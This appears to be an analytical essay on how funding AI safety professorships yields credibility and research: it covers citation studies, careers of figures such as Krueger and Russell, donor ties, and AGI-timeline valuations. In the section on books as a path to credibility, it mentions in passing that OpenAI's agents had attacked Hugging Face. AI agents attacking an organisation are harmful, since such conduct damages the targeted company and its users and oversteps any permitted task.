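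Doberstein's method would solve this problem. An experimenter could show researchers one technical essay and one philosophical essay, each under the name of a machine learning professor, a company researcher or an unknown author at a non-profit. Comparing responses across names and across essays would measure the effects of the messenger's credibility and of the message. Including both an unknown professor and a famous one would help separate the effect of the university post from that of the professor's reputation. Somebody suggested swapping the authors' names after the pilot, but its organisers doubted they would have the time, money or access to researchers.

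Surveys of trust don't supply the missing evidence. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers whom they would trust to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations ranked highest, averaging more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Respondents had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in Facebook. Professors may benefit from resembling a scientific association more than a company such as Facebook. But the question was about organisations and the power they might hold, and people can believe a company scientist's results without wanting the company to control AI.

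### Recognition and newcomers

Studies of scientific prizes offer some evidence that recognition can draw researchers to a subject. In 2021 Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi compared topics associated with a prize to similar topics without one. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers and attracted 37% more newcomers than the others. Extra funding did not explain the growth.

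The comparison can't rule out that prize committees are good at spotting topics that are about to grow. Even if the prizes caused all of the growth, the effect of one safety post on newcomers is probably well below 37%, because a whole discipline may hear about a major prize, whereas an appointment is news mainly to the department and to people already in the subject. Bengio and Hinton, two famous supporters of AI safety, received the Turing Award for deep learning, so any newcomers their award attracted were probably more interested in making AI work than in making it safe.

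A more direct test would compare university departments that hired safety faculty with departments that made an offer to a safety researcher who went elsewhere. If safety professors persuade their colleagues, existing staff should publish more on safety after the appointment than staff in departments whose offer was declined. If researchers changed their minds because of the models instead, both groups should have started publishing more on safety at about the same time, around 2020 to 2023. The comparison would have to exclude papers by the new professor and their students, which belong to the research and training returns.

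### What acceptance may cost

Some people in AI safety are not sure that more interest from mainstream researchers is a benefit, because researchers who enter a subject may change it. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, predicted that universities would do a growing share of safety research, and several readers replied that most of this research would miss the point.

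One reader thought it hard to publish at a serious AI venue without either demonstrating that something works or explaining something people have already observed. Nobody can yet do either for a system far more capable than people. Doctoral students need publications and their supervisors want them, so the students will tend to study how to stop today's chatbots from giving bomb-making instructions, though they may privately think that controlling future systems matters more. On this view, the need to publish narrows safety research to what conferences will accept, even if no reviewer is hostile to the subject.

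The AAAI alignment track included papers on Chinese essays and CAPTCHAs, which suggests that the worry has some basis. Krueger has a more serious concern than wasted effort. He fears that mainstream alignment research will make AI reliable enough to be very useful, and so to spread everywhere, but not reliable enough to be safe. In that case the research could increase the danger.

But work on current systems may help with later ones. Another reader of the post thought getting AI agents to reliably do what their trainers want would be a huge advance, whoever the trainers were. Universities also employ so many people that a low success rate could be enough. Even one of the gloomier readers guessed that 0.05% of academic safety research might prove critical. That is one paper in 2,000, so a track that accepts 97 papers a year would take about 20 years to produce one. The whole academic field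 could produce one much sooner, though someone would still have to recognise its importance.

Becoming mainstream too early could also lock in the wrong approach. Once hundreds of researchers have built careers on a set of methods, their courses, benchmarks and reviewing habits make the field harder to redirect than a small one. One critic imagined that safety researchers who stayed outside the mainstream for another year might find an approach that, once universities adopted it, solved the problem two years faster than the old one. In that case, entering the mainstream now would delay the solution by a year. The critic put the chance of something like this at 6% or more. The reply was that this was conceivable, but that extra money and people seem much more likely to speed up the research at least a little.

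The critic's own numbers support the reply. A 6% chance of losing a year is an expected loss of about three weeks. If early acceptance speeds up the research in the other 94% of cases, it breaks even by saving a little over three weeks in each. At a 25% chance of losing a year, it would have to save four months. The critic offered 6% as a minimum, and a year's delay would matter more if dangerous systems arrived within that year. Still, someone who wants to keep safety out of the mainstream has to believe either that a premature consensus is fairly likely or that additional researchers contribute almost nothing.

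The careers of people who took up alignment between 2020 and 2022, when it became useful for products, could help settle the disagreement. If many have since moved on to harder questions, such as how to supervise systems that surpass their supervisors, the diluted version of safety worked as an entry point to the field. If they and their students have kept to making chatbots behave well, the critics were right about the effects of acceptance. It would also help to compare safety researchers who became professors with similar ones who joined non-profits, on how often they changed topic and how quickly they took up ideas that began outside the conferences.

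## Whether the credibility comes from the post, the person or the funder

Nobody appears to have compared safety researchers who became professors with similar ones who joined non-profits. The careers of the field's best-known figures are a rough substitute. Some were eminent long before they spoke about the risks of AI, some became professors while already working on safety, and some gained influence without a professorship.

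### Fame first, post first, or no post at all

Hinton and Bengio had each been a professor for some 30 years when they began to warn publicly, in 2023, that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their university posts hadn't changed that year, so the posts can't explain why governments suddenly wanted their views. The warning was new, and it carried weight because it came from two founders of deep learning. Russell published the first edition of his textbook in 1995, two decades before he opened his centre. For all three, the position effect now looks small. If Bengio resigned from the Université de Montréal, most of the officials who want his advice would still want it.

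Hinton and Bengio owe some of their reputations to the posts they held earlier. Universities kept paying their salaries while they worked on neural networks, through years when most of the field considered that research a dead end. A post can therefore help build a person's own credibility over a career, but a donor who funds a young professor today can't count on that professor earning a reputation like Hinton's.

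Hadfield-Menell, Fisac and Krueger are closer to the kind of hire a donor would be paying for, since none of them was famous when a university first made him a professor. Hadfield-Menell has since co-chaired AAAI's alignment track, and Krueger has given evidence to a parliamentary committee. Their posts probably explain some of this. But universities picked these three out of many applicants because they were promising, and promising people get invitations wherever they work. To separate the effect of the post from that of the person, one would have to know what happened to the runners-up for the same jobs.

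Neither Paul Christiano nor Dan Hendrycks needed a professorship to influence policy. Christiano helped to develop reward modelling at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In April 2024 the US Department of Commerce made him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk. By October 2023 the center had registered its first federal lobbyist, as Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, and its political arm later co-sponsored the bill SB 1047.

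Both men do have doctorates from Berkeley, so a university had vouched for them, and a doctorate costs far less to fund than a chair. They are also on this list because they succeeded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of 50 safety professors influence policy, and 20 of 1,000 other safety researchers do. Four-fifths of the influential people would have no professorship, yet a professor would be five times as likely as the other researchers to become influential. So we can't tell from examples like Christiano how much a post helps.

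### What an honour did for papers already in print

The most careful attempt to isolate the effect of a prestigious appointment comes from biomedical research. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American non-profit, had appointed as investigators. Investigators stay at their universities, receive generous research budgets and may add "& HHMI" to their affiliation. Elite scientists, nearly all members of the National Academy of Sciences, choose them.

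Winners might attract more citations afterwards because they have more money or because they were better scientists to begin with. Azoulay and colleagues therefore counted new citations to papers the winners had published before their appointment. Neither the money nor the honour could improve a paper already in print, so any extra citations would have to come from more scientists noticing it or from a change in how they saw it.

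They paired each of these papers with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not the HHMI appointment. The two papers had appeared in the same journal in the same year, had a similar number of authors, and had been cited at almost the same rate until the appointment. Matches existed for 3,636 papers, nearly half of those the winners had written by then.

The effect was small. Papers that were at least two years old when their author won the appointment showed little or no gain on average. Papers published the year before it gained about three extra citations in the first year afterwards and 24 over ten years. The matched papers averaged 68, so the ten-year gain was 35%, enough to move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. For papers of all ages, MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* gives an increase of 12%, based on the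 version published in 2014.

Among the newest papers, those by less-cited winners gained about 2.9 citations a year, compared with 0.3 for those by well-cited winners. The gain was about twice as large in lower-profile journals as in prominent ones, and larger for papers on new subjects. Status evidently matters most when readers have little else to judge a paper by. This supports the guess, based on Doberstein's experiment, that a university post adds the most credibility for people who are unknown. AI safety is a new enough subject that many of its researchers are unknown.

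A new safety professorship could have a larger or smaller effect than an HHMI appointment. The HHMI winners were already professors, and both they and the comparison group were distinguished. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the same rise in status might do more for someone with lower status. But much of the honour presumably comes from having beaten strong competitors before a panel of eminent scientists, and a chair that exists because a donor cares about AI safety may impress people less. The citations also came from other scientists, and rose by roughly 20% within the winner's own field and 10% outside it. That difference is of borderline significance, but the honour may have had even less effect on legislators, who are further from the research.

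Azoulay and colleagues also repeated the usual comparison of papers written after the appointment. Winners' papers received about ten more citations than those of similarly accomplished scientists, but the gap shrank by more than a third when both papers had to come from the same journal. Anyone who credits all of a safety professor's invitations to the post is likely to overstate its effect in the same way. *Winners and runners-up alike?*, a smaller study of a Colombian science award, found no consistent rise in citations after the prize.

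### Would a chair only relabel existing work?

A donor might get even less than this if the university treats the money as a subsidy. One reader raised this objection in reply to *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that argued AI safety should become a respected academic field because academia is how the world tells "knowledge from quackery". The reader agreed with the aim but expected a university with an endowed chair in the subject to take the money, let its professors carry on as before, and add "AGI safety" to their CVs and press releases. The reader thought a grant for a particular project led by Russell or Steinhardt would be quite different, because a donor could judge the project on its merits.

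Some researchers relabel their work when a subject becomes fashionable. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described this in a 2024 paper on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Much of the interest in the field comes from people worried about AI safety. Transformer reports that demand for supervisors pushed some language researchers to embrace the term. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to.

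But money may not be the main cause. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. If that is approximately right, most researchers took up the subject without a safety donor paying them to, and some would presumably have relabelled their work anyway.

Relabelling existing work as AI safety would destroy most of a chair's research return but not necessarily its credibility return. A professorship of AI safety at a major university could make the subject look respectable even if its holder went on studying image recognition, and a student who wanted to write about extinction risk could point to it. But the holder would also gain authority to speak on a subject they hadn't thought much about. If a legislator asked whether the danger was real, the professor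 might say no, and the legislator would take that as the view of an AI safety expert. An endowed chair also outlasts its first holder, so a donor who is happy with the first appointment may not like later ones.

The university might also have hired the same person without the donor, which seems more likely now than it used to. Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and that academia has no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. If a department had a 60% chance of hiring a safety researcher anyway, the donor would be paying the full price for 40% of the position effect. This risk was much lower in 2016, when Russell's centre depended on a single large grant.

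A donor could guard against both problems by naming the professor, or by paying only for a post that the department had already declined to fund. But if the donor chooses the professor, the university's name may add less, because it no longer shows that independent academics thought this person was the best candidate.

### Write a book instead, or make another Russell

Another objection is that credible spokespeople are valuable but don't need to be professors. Someone good enough to win a tenured post could perhaps write three excellent books in the time a doctorate and postdoctoral work take, and so become known much sooner.

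*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the strongest example of credibility that doesn't come from a university post. Neither author is a professor, and Yudkowsky has no degree. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the book persuaded Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, that AI threatens human survival. Soares said that on a recent visit to Washington he had arranged to meet one representative, but about six came to ask how much time was left and what they should do.

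The example is weaker as evidence that books work quickly. Yudkowsky had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works, about 25 years before the book came out, which is longer than most people take to become a professor. Soares said he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. The crowded meeting came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, so the legislators may have been reacting more to the news than to the book. Mowshowitz shares Yudkowsky and Soares's fears, and accounts like his naturally leave out the books about AI risk that no legislator read.

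A book can spread a reputation, but the author often needs to have one already. Pearl said Russell's book persuaded him partly because Russell was a leading authority. An unknown author would find it harder to get a publisher or a reader like Pearl. A book also wouldn't help its author much in becoming a conference chair. Russell wrote his while running the Berkeley centre, which suggests that a university post and a popular book go well together.

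The opposite proposal is to deliberately create more figures like Russell. People with academic connections would help promising safety researchers get conference invitations, co-authorships, scholarships and teaching positions, until some of them became authorities themselves. The HHMI results are somewhat encouraging for this plan, because the least established scientists gained the most from public recognition. But the gains were modest and came from a competition that outsiders respected. If safety researchers mainly invited and cited one another, other academics would soon ignore the honours.

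Russell's authority also came from work that had little to do with safety. Universities use his textbook because it explains AI well, and help with invitations would not have produced it. The plan would therefore have to favour people who could become leading researchers in ordinary machine learning, and it would depend on them still caring about safety by then.

Persuading people who are already eminent may be cheaper than endowing posts. Hinton and Bengio brought decades of reputation to AI safety without anyone having to endow a chair. But no donor can claim credit for this, since the two seem to have changed their minds mostly because of progress in AI.

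### When the donor has a known view

Officials may ask who paid for a post, whoever holds it. A few donors fund a great deal of the work in AI safety. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, including universities and individual researchers. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or funding programmes. A professor with a government grant has less to explain about where the money came from. However, Transformer says that American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment, so a new chair in the United States would probably depend on one of the same few donors.

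The donors and researchers also belong to the same social world. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces how the community spread its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. In the summary of a talk at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, Shazeda Ahmed observed that the community's members work throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, which assures them a continuing say in debates about AI. A legislator who hears the same warning from a professor, a think tank and a company researcher may therefore be hearing from people who read the same forum and have the same funder.

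This weakens the professor's testimony even if the donor never interferes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all AI professors would call for strict regulation if the danger were real, and a fifth would if it weren't. A legislator who starts at 50% should move to about 71% on hearing such a call from a professor picked at random. But if a donor funds only people who already want strict regulation, perhaps 95% of the professors it funds would call for it if the danger were real, and 90% if it weren't. The same call should then move the legislator only to 51%. She would learn almost nothing from the mere fact that a professor holds this opinion, though the professor's arguments and evidence might still persuade her.

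Donor ties have not kept safety organisations out of Washington. By October 2023, according to Matsakis, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. One new think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was funded through one Open Philanthropy grantee and was coordinating with another, the well-established Center for a New American Security. The AI Policy Institute, which had anonymous donors, said it had already met two dozen lawmakers. None of these organisations needed a university's name to get meetings, though getting a meeting doesn't prove that anyone believed what they said.

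Opponents now treat such ties as an argument in themselves. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* accuses the movement of a premeditated effort to win public support for slowing AI down. As evidence, it cites a non-profit leader's 2015 account on the Effective Altruism Forum and his 2016 conference talk. Shared donors and old acquaintances may explain why people agree, but they don't show that anyone coordinated a campaign, let alone that the warnings are false. But a large donor's grant to a professor would be far easier to find than an old forum account, and it would be almost enough for an official looking for a reason to ignore the professor.

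It is unknown whether a university's name still adds as much credibility after this kind of disclosure. Doberstein's analysts marked research down when it carried the name of a group they saw as ideological, which suggests that "University of Toronto, with funding from an advocacy group" would score between the university alone and the advocacy group alone. Expert bodies may object less to such funding. Applicants for the EU's scientific panel had to declare it, yet the panel's members include Gleave and Hobbhahn, who lead the kind of non-profit that depends heavily on safety donors. Repeating Doberstein's experiment with a funding line under the university's name would give a better answer. Some analysts would see no funder, and others would see a government agency, a safety donor or an AI company.

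Once a donor has endowed a chair and the professor has tenure, the donor can't take the salary back, whereas a non-profit may need the same donor again next year. The professor can therefore risk annoying the donor, and an official who understands this has more reason to trust what the professor says. But professors also need money for students and computing, and some non-profit leaders criticise their funders' favourite ideas anyway. Hendrycks, whose organisation had Open Philanthropy's support, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it partly to grant-makers.

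More donors are on the way, but their ties to the AI industry may create a different problem. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and many of them want to spend money on AI safety. He warns that if the money flows too narrowly and visibly, it "raises suspicion, and invites pushback". He was writing about political spending, but a chair endowed by an Anthropic shareholder would raise similar doubts. It would make the professor less dependent on the older donors but tie the post to somebody with a stake in the industry.

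### Professors with a second employer

Some professors have a more direct tie because they also work for an AI company. LeCun had posts at New York University and Meta when he opposed SB 1047, and Savarese has posts at Stanford and Salesforce. The EU's panel excludes such people, but the UN's does not.

When a politician cites someone simply as an academic, as Pelosi cited Li, the university's name keeps its full value as long as the audience hasn't heard about the person's second job. It would presumably lose some of that value if a reporter mentioned the job later.

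Machine learning researchers may not mind if a professor also has a company affiliation. WSDM's reviewers favoured papers from top companies at least as strongly as papers from top universities, so the second affiliation might even help. It can also give the professor access to the newest models. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers think they have to work in industry to study these models, although some company employees say they have little more access than academics do. But the affiliation may reduce the professor's credibility with officials whenever the professor's advice suits the company.

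People who work on AI policy disagree about how much that should matter, and *AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026) collects several of their views. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on government, argued that AI companies "should be the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argued, in effect, that governments know too little to regulate well alone, because companies have distinct knowledge of what their models can do and how well safety tests work. Chilukuri might therefore see a professor with a part-time company job as a useful go-between, while Hauser might see the same professor as a lobbyist.

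Whether someone's advice serves their employer may matter more than where they work. An official has good reason to discount LeCun's opposition to a bill that would have regulated Meta, but would have less reason to discount a warning from him about Meta's own models. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who helped run AAAI's 2025 conference, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and later chaired its safety committee, which can delay the release of a model. His tie to OpenAI would make him more believable if he announced that a model was too dangerous to release. If he announced that it was safe, people would want to know what he had seen, and a confidentiality agreement might stop him from telling them.

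## How soon credibility and research each pay off

The argument for funding credibility when time is short is that people can believe a new professor long before the professor's research has changed anything. Whether that is right depends partly on when one starts counting, and partly on whether the results being compared are at the same stage. An invitation to advise a minister is an early result of credibility and a preprint is an early result of research, but neither has yet made anyone safer. The corresponding late results are a changed decision and a method that an AI company adopts. Credibility will look faster if its early results are compared with the late results of research, and the reverse comparison will favour research.

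### Three starting points

The lags in this table are rough estimates based on the usual academic calendar and a few people's careers, not on a survey. Any of them could easily be off by a year or more for a particular person.

| Clock starts when | First extra preprint | First credibility from a post |
|---|---|---|
| A sitting professor gets a grant | 3 to 12 months | No wait, but the grant adds little |
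| A university advertises a new post | 2 to 3 years | About 1 year |
| A student starts a doctorate | 1 to 2 years | 7 to 9 years |

A grant to a sitting professor can produce research quickly. Transformer points out that a publishable result in biology or astrophysics can take a six-year doctorate, but experiments in AI are much faster. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the publication that even the quickest conferences take about three months. AAAI invited papers for its alignment track about seven months before the meeting. Researchers can post a preprint without waiting for a conference. The grant adds little credibility at first because the professor already has the title. But a grant that launches a centre, like the one at Berkeley, also gives officials and students a new institution to approach.

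Credibility is most likely to pay off before research when a post is newly advertised. Universities typically advertise in the autumn, interview in the new year and expect the new professor to start the following autumn. Some professors start later; Hadfield-Menell, for example, planned to spend a year at Facebook before joining MIT. From the first day, the university's name will be on everything the new professor sends to officials who have never heard of them. The extra research takes longer to appear. The professor would have written papers in any job, so the post mainly adds the work of students who would otherwise have studied something else, and they first have to apply, enrol and learn the subject.

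Seeking tenure can delay the benefits of credibility. American universities usually decide on tenure in about the sixth year, based largely on the candidate's research. An assistant professor who cautiously waited until then to advise officials would start about seven years after the post was advertised.

For a student starting a doctorate, research pays off years before credibility does. An American doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years, and many graduates then spend a year or two as postdoctoral researchers and another year applying for jobs. David Krueger began his graduate training in Montreal in 2013 and became a professor in 2021. He has told a Canadian parliamentary committee that superintelligent AI is about five years away if nobody acts. On that timeline, it would arrive before a student starting now could become a professor and use the credibility of the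 post.

However, students can influence a government before they have a doctorate or a professorship. Nitarshan Rajkumar paused his doctorate in April 2023 to join Britain's science department. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a research team within the department, he was the department's only specialist in the most advanced AI that June, with three years' experience. The team's chair, Ian Hogarth, credited him with having "materially influenced" many of the country's efforts to invest in AI safety. This influence was a return on Rajkumar's knowledge rather than on academic credentials.

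### From preprint to practice

If a machine learning paper can appear within months, the slow part of the research return may be getting someone to use the paper. Nobody appears to have measured how long it usually takes for AI safety papers to be used in companies or policy documents. In individual cases, it has taken from about a month to several years.

Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published their version of reward modelling in 2017. OpenAI made language models trained in this way the default for its customers in early 2022. This took more than four years partly because the language models that most needed the method didn't exist until 2020. A professor outside the company might have waited longer, because several of the method's inventors had worked at OpenAI and didn't have to persuade an unfamiliar company to read their paper.

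Officials can act much faster on research they have asked for. For example, Senator Wiener strengthened SB 53 the month after the governor's working group reported. But most safety papers are about questions that no official has asked.

Some researchers think even a few months is too long to spend on a paper. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AGI within two years may feel that they "can't be standing around writing". Their impatience is understandable, but if a company takes four years to use the result, skipping the paper saves relatively little time.

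Credibility might shorten the wait for research to pay off. Suppose a company would take four years to adopt a professor's method on its merits, but only three if its engineers already trusted the professor. Credibility would then pay off in the third year, by letting the company use the research a year earlier. Asking which return came first makes little sense here, because the credibility had no effect until the research did.

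### Krueger's path into government

Krueger is a good example of a new safety professor who soon had an official role. He joined the University of Cambridge in 2021. The ARM Fund's *David Krueger* records a $200,000 grant that February for computing resources for his group, which had fewer than two graphics processors per member.

In May 2023, about 27 months after the grant, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which Krueger says he initiated. According to the Center, the statement was meant to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts already shared that concern.

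The statement was persuasive mainly because of who else signed it. Of the first 50 signatories listed, 21 are professors, starting with Hinton and Bengio, and most of the rest worked for technology companies. Krueger had studied under Bengio in Montreal before Cambridge hired him, so his new professorship may have done little to help him get such signatures.

In September 2023 the Taskforce announced that Krueger was helping plan its research before the Bletchley Park summit. He had been a professor for about two years, and the grant was about two and a half years old. The Taskforce introduced him by his Cambridge post and research group, which suggests it expected the post to impress people.

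Decisions followed quickly. At the summit in November, nine AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their models before and after release. The British government also turned the Taskforce into a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) reported that by February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their release, and announced that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy after six months. If Krueger influenced the institute's design, his credibility affected an institution within three years of his appointment, which is less time than OpenAI took to bring reward modelling to its customers.

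It is unclear how much Krueger influenced the Taskforce. The leading companies had promised it deep access to their models before it announced his role. It was recruiting from DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profits, and in 11 weeks it grew from one specialist to a team with more than 50 years of combined experience. The government was hiring so quickly that it might have recruited Krueger just as readily from a non-profit.

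### From Georgetown to the White House

Georgetown University launched its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in February 2019. It had a $55 million grant and planned to start with about 15 staff, according to the news report *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology*. CSET is a policy research centre, and few of its staff would count as safety faculty. But it had a university's name, money from Open Philanthropy and a subject officials didn't yet understand well, so it resembles what an AI safety donor might try to build.

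CSET's people reached the White House in about two years. CSET reported that President-elect Biden named its senior fellow Tarun Chhabra senior director for technology on the National Security Council in January 2021. Jason Matheny, CSET's founder, followed in March. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny then brought in Benjamin Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who led CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, under a law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

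In October 2022, the administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, the policy most closely associated with the group. The Examiner cites a description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the restrictions. In WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, several former officials call Chhabra's skill and determination central to making the strategy happen. WIRED adds that scholars with a bold idea often join a government, but officials seldom act on it so quickly.

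In December 2019, ten months after CSET's launch, its research fellow Saif Khan wrote a memo that the centre describes as identifying "chokepoints" for limiting China's access to key chipmaking technology. The controls came 34 months later, so uptake took about three-quarters of the time between the centre's launch and the policy. Khan eventually followed his colleagues to the National Security Council, where he worked on chips and AI, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*. The memo and the government jobs presumably helped each other, since officials who already knew the research could argue for it from inside. Both returns came in the same month.

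Most of this seems to come from the people's own backgrounds. Chhabra had served on President Obama's National Security Council staff. Matheny had run the research agency of the US intelligence services and sat on a national commission on AI, as CSET notes. Both might have got the same jobs if they had been working at any other respectable institution. Buchanan is a better example of someone who went straight from a professorship to the White House, but the man who hired him had been his director at CSET and could judge his work without relying on Georgetown's name.

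The timing of the election also determined much of the lag. CSET's staff might have waited four years for the same change of administration if the center had opened in 2017, or one year if it had opened in early 2020, although opening later would have left them with less research to bring.

It is also debatable whether the chip controls benefited AI safety. Chhabra defends them as a way to stop American technology from strengthening the militaries of US adversaries. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI might welcome anything that slows its development, or might fear that the controls made China and the United States race harder.

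### How many safety professors get an official role

Krueger and CSET are well known because they got into government, so we can't use their lags to estimate how often researchers get there. Public lists of researchers allow a rough estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* names 58 people, and the British Taskforce and the institute that succeeded it gave official roles to three of them, or about 5%. Bengio joined the advisory board, Yarin Gal of Oxford became a research director, and Krueger helped to plan the research.

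The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* lists 64 faculty members, including Krueger but not the other two. Nineteen people are on both lists, so the lists together contain 103 people, 3% of whom had one of these British roles.

The true share with an official role anywhere is certainly higher, because the count covers one British body in its first few months and leaves out other governments, the EU and the UN. Russell is on both lists and has advised the UN Secretary-General, but he is not one of the three. The lists are also broad. One of the supervisors works at the Allen Institute for AI, which is not a university, and many of the others study interpretability or security without necessarily making catastrophic risk their main concern. Removing such people would raise the percentage. Both lists are out of date and still place Krueger at Cambridge, which he left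 in 2024.

The lag between becoming a professor and starting a British role was about two years for Krueger and about 30 for Bengio. Gal's lag presumably falls between theirs, since he was already an associate professor when he joined. An average would be misleading, because all three started in 2023, when the British government decided it needed AI experts.

Endowing a chair makes it more likely that a suitable expert is available when a government wants one, though it doesn't make the government want one sooner. A professor appointed in 2021 was as available in 2023 as one appointed 30 years earlier. A post advertised in the spring of 2023 would have been too late, because the eventual holder would probably still have been applying when the summit opened. So even if credibility takes effect on a professor's first day, a donor has to fund the post at least a year before anyone knows it will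 be useful.

### How long credibility lasts

Early credibility helps little unless it lasts until the decision it is meant to influence. If a professor's credibility faded by 10% a year without new research, 59% of it would be left after five years, compared with 17% if it faded by 30% a year. Nobody seems to have measured how fast officials' trust in AI researchers fades.

Recognition among scientists seems to fade slowly. For the newest papers in the HHMI study, the gain of about three citations in the first year fell only to an average of about 2.3 a year over the next nine. But the winners were still well-funded researchers, so the result can't show what happens to scientists who stop doing good research.

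Krueger's credibility has outlasted his government role. In 2025, CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, appointed him to one of its AI chairs, and he founded Evitable to campaign against the race to build superintelligent AI. Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, reports that Krueger has since called many of the British institute's methods "silly" and "BS". His criticism probably carries more weight with outsiders because he helped to set up the institute. He still does technical research, so his career doesn't show whether credibility would last without it either. According to AISI, Gal and Bengio still had their roles a year after the institute's launch.

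Credibility with one government can become a liability under the next. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows borrowed from outside organisations might be shaping policy to benefit their funders. The Examiner also reports that the Trump administration later rescinded a rule restricting chip exports. By then, the credibility of CSET's best-known people belonged largely to them rather than the university. Matheny now runs the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation; Chhabra leads national security policy at Anthropic; and Buchanan is a professor at Johns Hopkins.

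CSET has had to keep producing new research to stay relevant. In January 2026 the news site Axios featured a CSET workshop report on how AI companies use their own systems to speed up AI research. Press coverage is only an early result, but the centre would not have got it with its 2019 work on chips.

A professor's title lasts longer than the knowledge behind it. Someone who wins tenure for work on the models of 2021 can still be a professor in 2041, and an official who relies on the title may not notice that the advice is out of date. Hobbhahn said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years in the rest of the world. If that is even roughly right, a safety professor who stops doing research will become a poor adviser long before officials stop asking for advice.

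## Adding credibility to valuations that depend on AGI timelines

Gaining credibility a year or two earlier is worth a lot if the danger is two years away, but little if it is decades away. Estimating this value requires a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, will arrive. This forecast, called an AGI timeline, gives a probability of arrival for each year. A timeline-based valuation multiplies the benefit expected in each future year by the probability that AGI has not yet arrived, on the assumption that safety work done after that point is useless.

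People who worry about AI have used calculations like this to decide whether to take a doctorate, which programmes to fund and how fast to spend. Some of these calculations leave out credibility, but others include it.

### What existing valuations count

In early 2023 a careers adviser worked through an example for people who feared that AGI would come too soon for a doctorate to be worthwhile. The adviser used a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The forecast gave a 9% chance that AGI, as the question defined it, had already arrived, and a 41% chance that it was more than six years away. If AGI was still to come, the chance that it would arrive after a six-year doctorate was therefore 41/91, or 45%. If work done after AGI is useless, the delay leaves 45% of the career's value, so the doctorate is worthwhile if it makes someone a little more than twice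 as effective.

The adviser didn't want anyone to take the 45% literally. Forecasts of this kind are unreliable, and doctoral students do research during those six years. A person's suitability for a doctorate probably matters more than the timeline. The example also leaves a career's value undefined. Credibility could be part of that value, but the example applies one percentage to the whole, so it can't show what happens if one benefit arrives before another.

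A critic replied that the example treats every year of work before AGI as equally valuable. The critic guessed that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger arrived. A year of work makes more difference to a small field than to a large one, so a year now might be worth three to ten times as much as a year a decade later. (Growth of 10–20% compounds to between 2.6 and 6.2 times over ten years, and a factor of ten needs about 26%.) Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people can't do in one year what ten could do in ten.

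The adviser agreed that growth belonged in the model but said it left out other factors, most of which favour later work. Work probably keeps some value after AGI. A doctorate cuts out the most junior years of a career rather than delaying the whole career. People working just before AGI will have a better idea of what it looks like, and research leaders may become more useful as the field fills with juniors who need direction.

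Neither of them discussed credibility, but both arguments apply to it. The first respected professor to take AI safety seriously in public presumably did more for its legitimacy than the hundredth will. But officials may want advice most once dangerous systems exist.

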